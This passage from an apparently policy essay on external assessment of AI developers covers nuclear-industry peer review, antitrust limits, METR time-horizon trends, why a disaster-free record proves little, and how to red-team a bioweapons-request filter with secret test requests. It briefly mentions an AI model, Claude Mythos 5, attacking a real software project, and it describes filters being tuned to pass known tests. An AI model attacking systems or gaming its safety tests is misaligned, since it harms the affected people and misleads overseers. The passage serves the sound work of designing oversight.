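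The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) describes its reviews in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*. A team visits each plant about every two years. The larger reviews have usually involved 18 to 25 experts, who watch the plant's operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO borrows many reviewers from its members and expected to borrow about 650 for short assignments in 2025. It grades each plant from 1 to 5 and reports the result to the utility's chief executive. A related board accredits training programmes and can put them on probation or withdraw accreditation, much as a college accreditor does.

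These peers do not seem to have been lenient. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho (2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*) that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh had a reason to praise INPO's process, since the NRC was planning to cut its own inspections. But Camacho also cites a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that found INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns.

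Peer review can work with only a few peers if they have a strong reason to be strict. The nuclear utilities accepted it because one company's actions affect all of them, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. Another accident could have turned the public against every plant in the country. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations also puts pressure on weak performers. It shows the chief executives a ranking of their companies at a closed session each year, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. It sends its reports to the industry's collective insurer and can suspend a member that ignores it.

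Like nuclear utilities, AI developers may have a common interest in one another's safety, because a disaster at one could bring restrictions on all. But they have had no accident comparable to Three Mile Island, and a smaller failure might just send one company's customers to its rivals. Ellis doubted that other industries could copy INPO, partly because nuclear utilities used nearly identical technology and mostly served different regions.

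New nuclear companies are less keen on INPO. Camacho reported that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to another company said it was too early to commit to a framework built around larger reactors. More may join once they have plants to run, but their hesitation suggests that peer review is harder to sustain among newcomers with different technologies.

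### Secrets and competition law

Ellis also noted that nuclear utilities had no trade secrets to protect from one another. INPO's members must keep its reports confidential and may not use them to gain a competitive advantage. AI developers could adopt the same rule, but it would be hard to enforce because an engineer who has seen a rival's training method cannot forget it. Anthropic would presumably not show OpenAI's engineers the research evidence it let METR see but not publish.

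Competition law is another obstacle. When an accreditor sanctions one college out of thousands, the reviewers' own colleges gain almost nothing. But if four AI developers voted to delay a fifth's new model, they could take many of its customers. A court might treat the vote as the act of a cartel, even if the developers gave safety reasons for it.

Fear of antitrust law already limits cooperation on safety, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation (training a model on another company's outputs) and had not discussed how to counter it. The government added to the uncertainty in late 2024 by withdrawing its general guidelines on collaboration among competitors.

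The fear has some basis. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (September 2026) reported on an antitrust suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development.

A bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026 would protect companies that cooperate in good faith on certain AI security risks, and would let them coordinate delays if they notified the Justice Department first. Just Security's article on the bill is not neutral, because its writers belong to an institute that advised the sponsors and supports the bill.

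Some officials suspect AI companies' motives for seeking a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The administration called the request "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that the chair of the Federal Trade Commission doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an exemption.

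The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, informally surveyed antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition.

These arguments mostly concern agreements to slow development, which are legally riskier than reading a rival's safety report. Still, using an independent assessor avoids much of the legal risk, because each developer can deal with the assessor separately and the assessor has no product of its own to sell.

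### Ten times the task length in a year

METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that it doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, if a developer's best model had a time horizon of three hours at one annual review, its successor could have one of thirty hours at the next.

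A college may go ten years between full reviews, which would be far too long for an AI developer. Many other accreditation deadlines would also be far too long. WSCUC, for example, gives a college up to two years to correct the faults behind a warning. At METR's rate, the time horizon would be about 100 times longer at the end of those two years.

The trend in METR's time horizons seems fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 percent. Even with an error of that size, the horizons would still grow between 8-fold and 13-fold each year. The horizons themselves are less certain, because one kind of systematic error could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

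A tenfold longer time horizon does not make a model ten times as capable or dangerous. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

A year-old review may be of little use in assessing a developer's current model. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so it recommends a new review for each new model. Management and safety culture change more slowly, so an annual review may be enough for those.

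### Why a clean record says little

A college that admits 1,000 students a year eventually has 1,000 results a year that others can use to judge it. These results are available late and can be misleading, but a very low graduation rate is hard to miss. By contrast, the worst harm from AI might be a single disaster, with no earlier, smaller ones from which to estimate its likelihood.

Suppose that each of five AI developers has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in any year. The chance that none of them causes one in ten years is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 60 percent. The industry would probably have a perfect record over that decade, despite a risk that most people would find intolerable.

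Evidence accumulates slowly, as the table shows. A clean record rules out a level of risk with 95 percent confidence if that level would produce a clean record less than 5 percent of the time.

| Years without a disaster at five developers | Developer-years | Chance of this record if the yearly risk is 1% | Yearly risk per developer that the record rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 95.1% | Above 45% |
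| 10 | 50 | 60.5% | Above 5.8% |
| 20 | 100 | 36.6% | Above 3.0% |
| 60 | 300 | 4.9% | Above 1.0% |

Ruling out a 1 percent annual risk of disaster per developer would take about 300 developer-years without a disaster, or 60 years for five developers. If five developers went ten years without one, the annual risk could still be almost 6 percent per developer, or about a one-in-four chance each year of at least one disaster among the five.

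Even these figures are optimistic, because they depend on the risk staying the same. If models change so much that only the past year is relevant, the first row of the table applies. The calculation also treats the developers as independent, but they use similar methods and could share the same flaw.

Smaller incidents, such as Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software project, are more informative. But nobody knows how many such incidents to expect for each disaster, so counting them does not give the probability of a disaster.

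### Twelve requests out of 1,000

Assessors can instead measure failures that are common enough to count. For example, they could test a filter meant to block requests for help with biological weapons by sending it 1,000 harmful requests the developer has not seen and counting how many get through. This would measure an outcome, whereas asking whether the developer has a procedure for testing the filter is a question about process, which the developer could answer by sending a document.

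Suppose 12 of 1,000 requests get through, a failure rate of 1.2 percent. Another 1,000 requests of the same kind might give a slightly different rate, so the assessor should also report the 95 percent confidence interval, which runs from about 0.6 to 2.1 percent.

If the standard allows a failure rate of at most 2 percent, the filter's measured rate is within the limit, but the interval extends slightly above it, so the assessor cannot be confident that the true rate is low enough. With 10,000 requests and 120 failures, the interval would narrow to about 1.0 to 1.4 percent, and the filter would clearly pass. The standard should state in advance whether the measured rate or the top of the interval has to be below the limit.

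The interval accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that the assessor's requests are cruder than a real attacker's. If the same trick caused all 12 failures, anyone who learned it could get through nearly every time. Even without a trick, someone would have a better-than-even chance of getting through at least once in 58 independent attempts, unless the developer noticed and closed the account.

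A filter could also score perfectly by blocking every question about biology, much as a college can raise its graduation rate by rejecting weaker applicants. The assessor should therefore send harmless requests too and count how many the filter blocks.

The developer must not see the test beforehand because its 1,000 requests are a sample meant to represent all the harmful requests people might send. If engineers adjust the filter until it blocks those requests, the failure rate on the test may fall to zero while similar requests with different wording still get through. This can happen without dishonesty, since engineers naturally fix the failures they know about. Chilean degree programmes may likewise have improved their graduation rates before a review without teaching any better.

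To hide the test, the assessor should keep the wording of the requests secret, but it can publish the types of request and the pass mark. It should send the requests from ordinary-looking accounts so the developer cannot give them special treatment. Afterwards the developer needs to see the 12 failures to repair the filter. The retest needs new requests, because the developer's computers may have recorded all 1,000 old ones.

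### No equivalent of student aid

Colleges need accreditation to receive federal student aid, but AI developers get their money from customers and investors, and no comparable subsidy depends on an assessor's approval. Unless a law gives its decisions force, an assessor can withhold little more than a favourable opinion. The first college associations were in the same position.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes making audits a condition of some government contracts. This would give developers a reason to cooperate, but the government is only one customer and may want the strongest model too much to refuse it. The paper also suggests requiring developers who sell to the government to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. An insurer could charge more after a bad audit. However, insurers normally set prices based on past claims, and they could learn little about the risk from a few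 years without a disaster. The damage might also be more than any insurer could pay.

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get legal permission to release a model. This permission is a closer equivalent to student aid because it affects sales to every customer. The two are still not fully equivalent, because a developer that could not sell a model might keep using it for its own research.

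Such a penalty would in one way be easier to use than the loss of student aid, because many customers could switch to another company's model within days, while students who change college may lose credits and time. Businesses that have built software around one model would find it harder to switch. But easy switching also means that other developers gain more from a rival's penalty, which is another reason not to let them vote on it.
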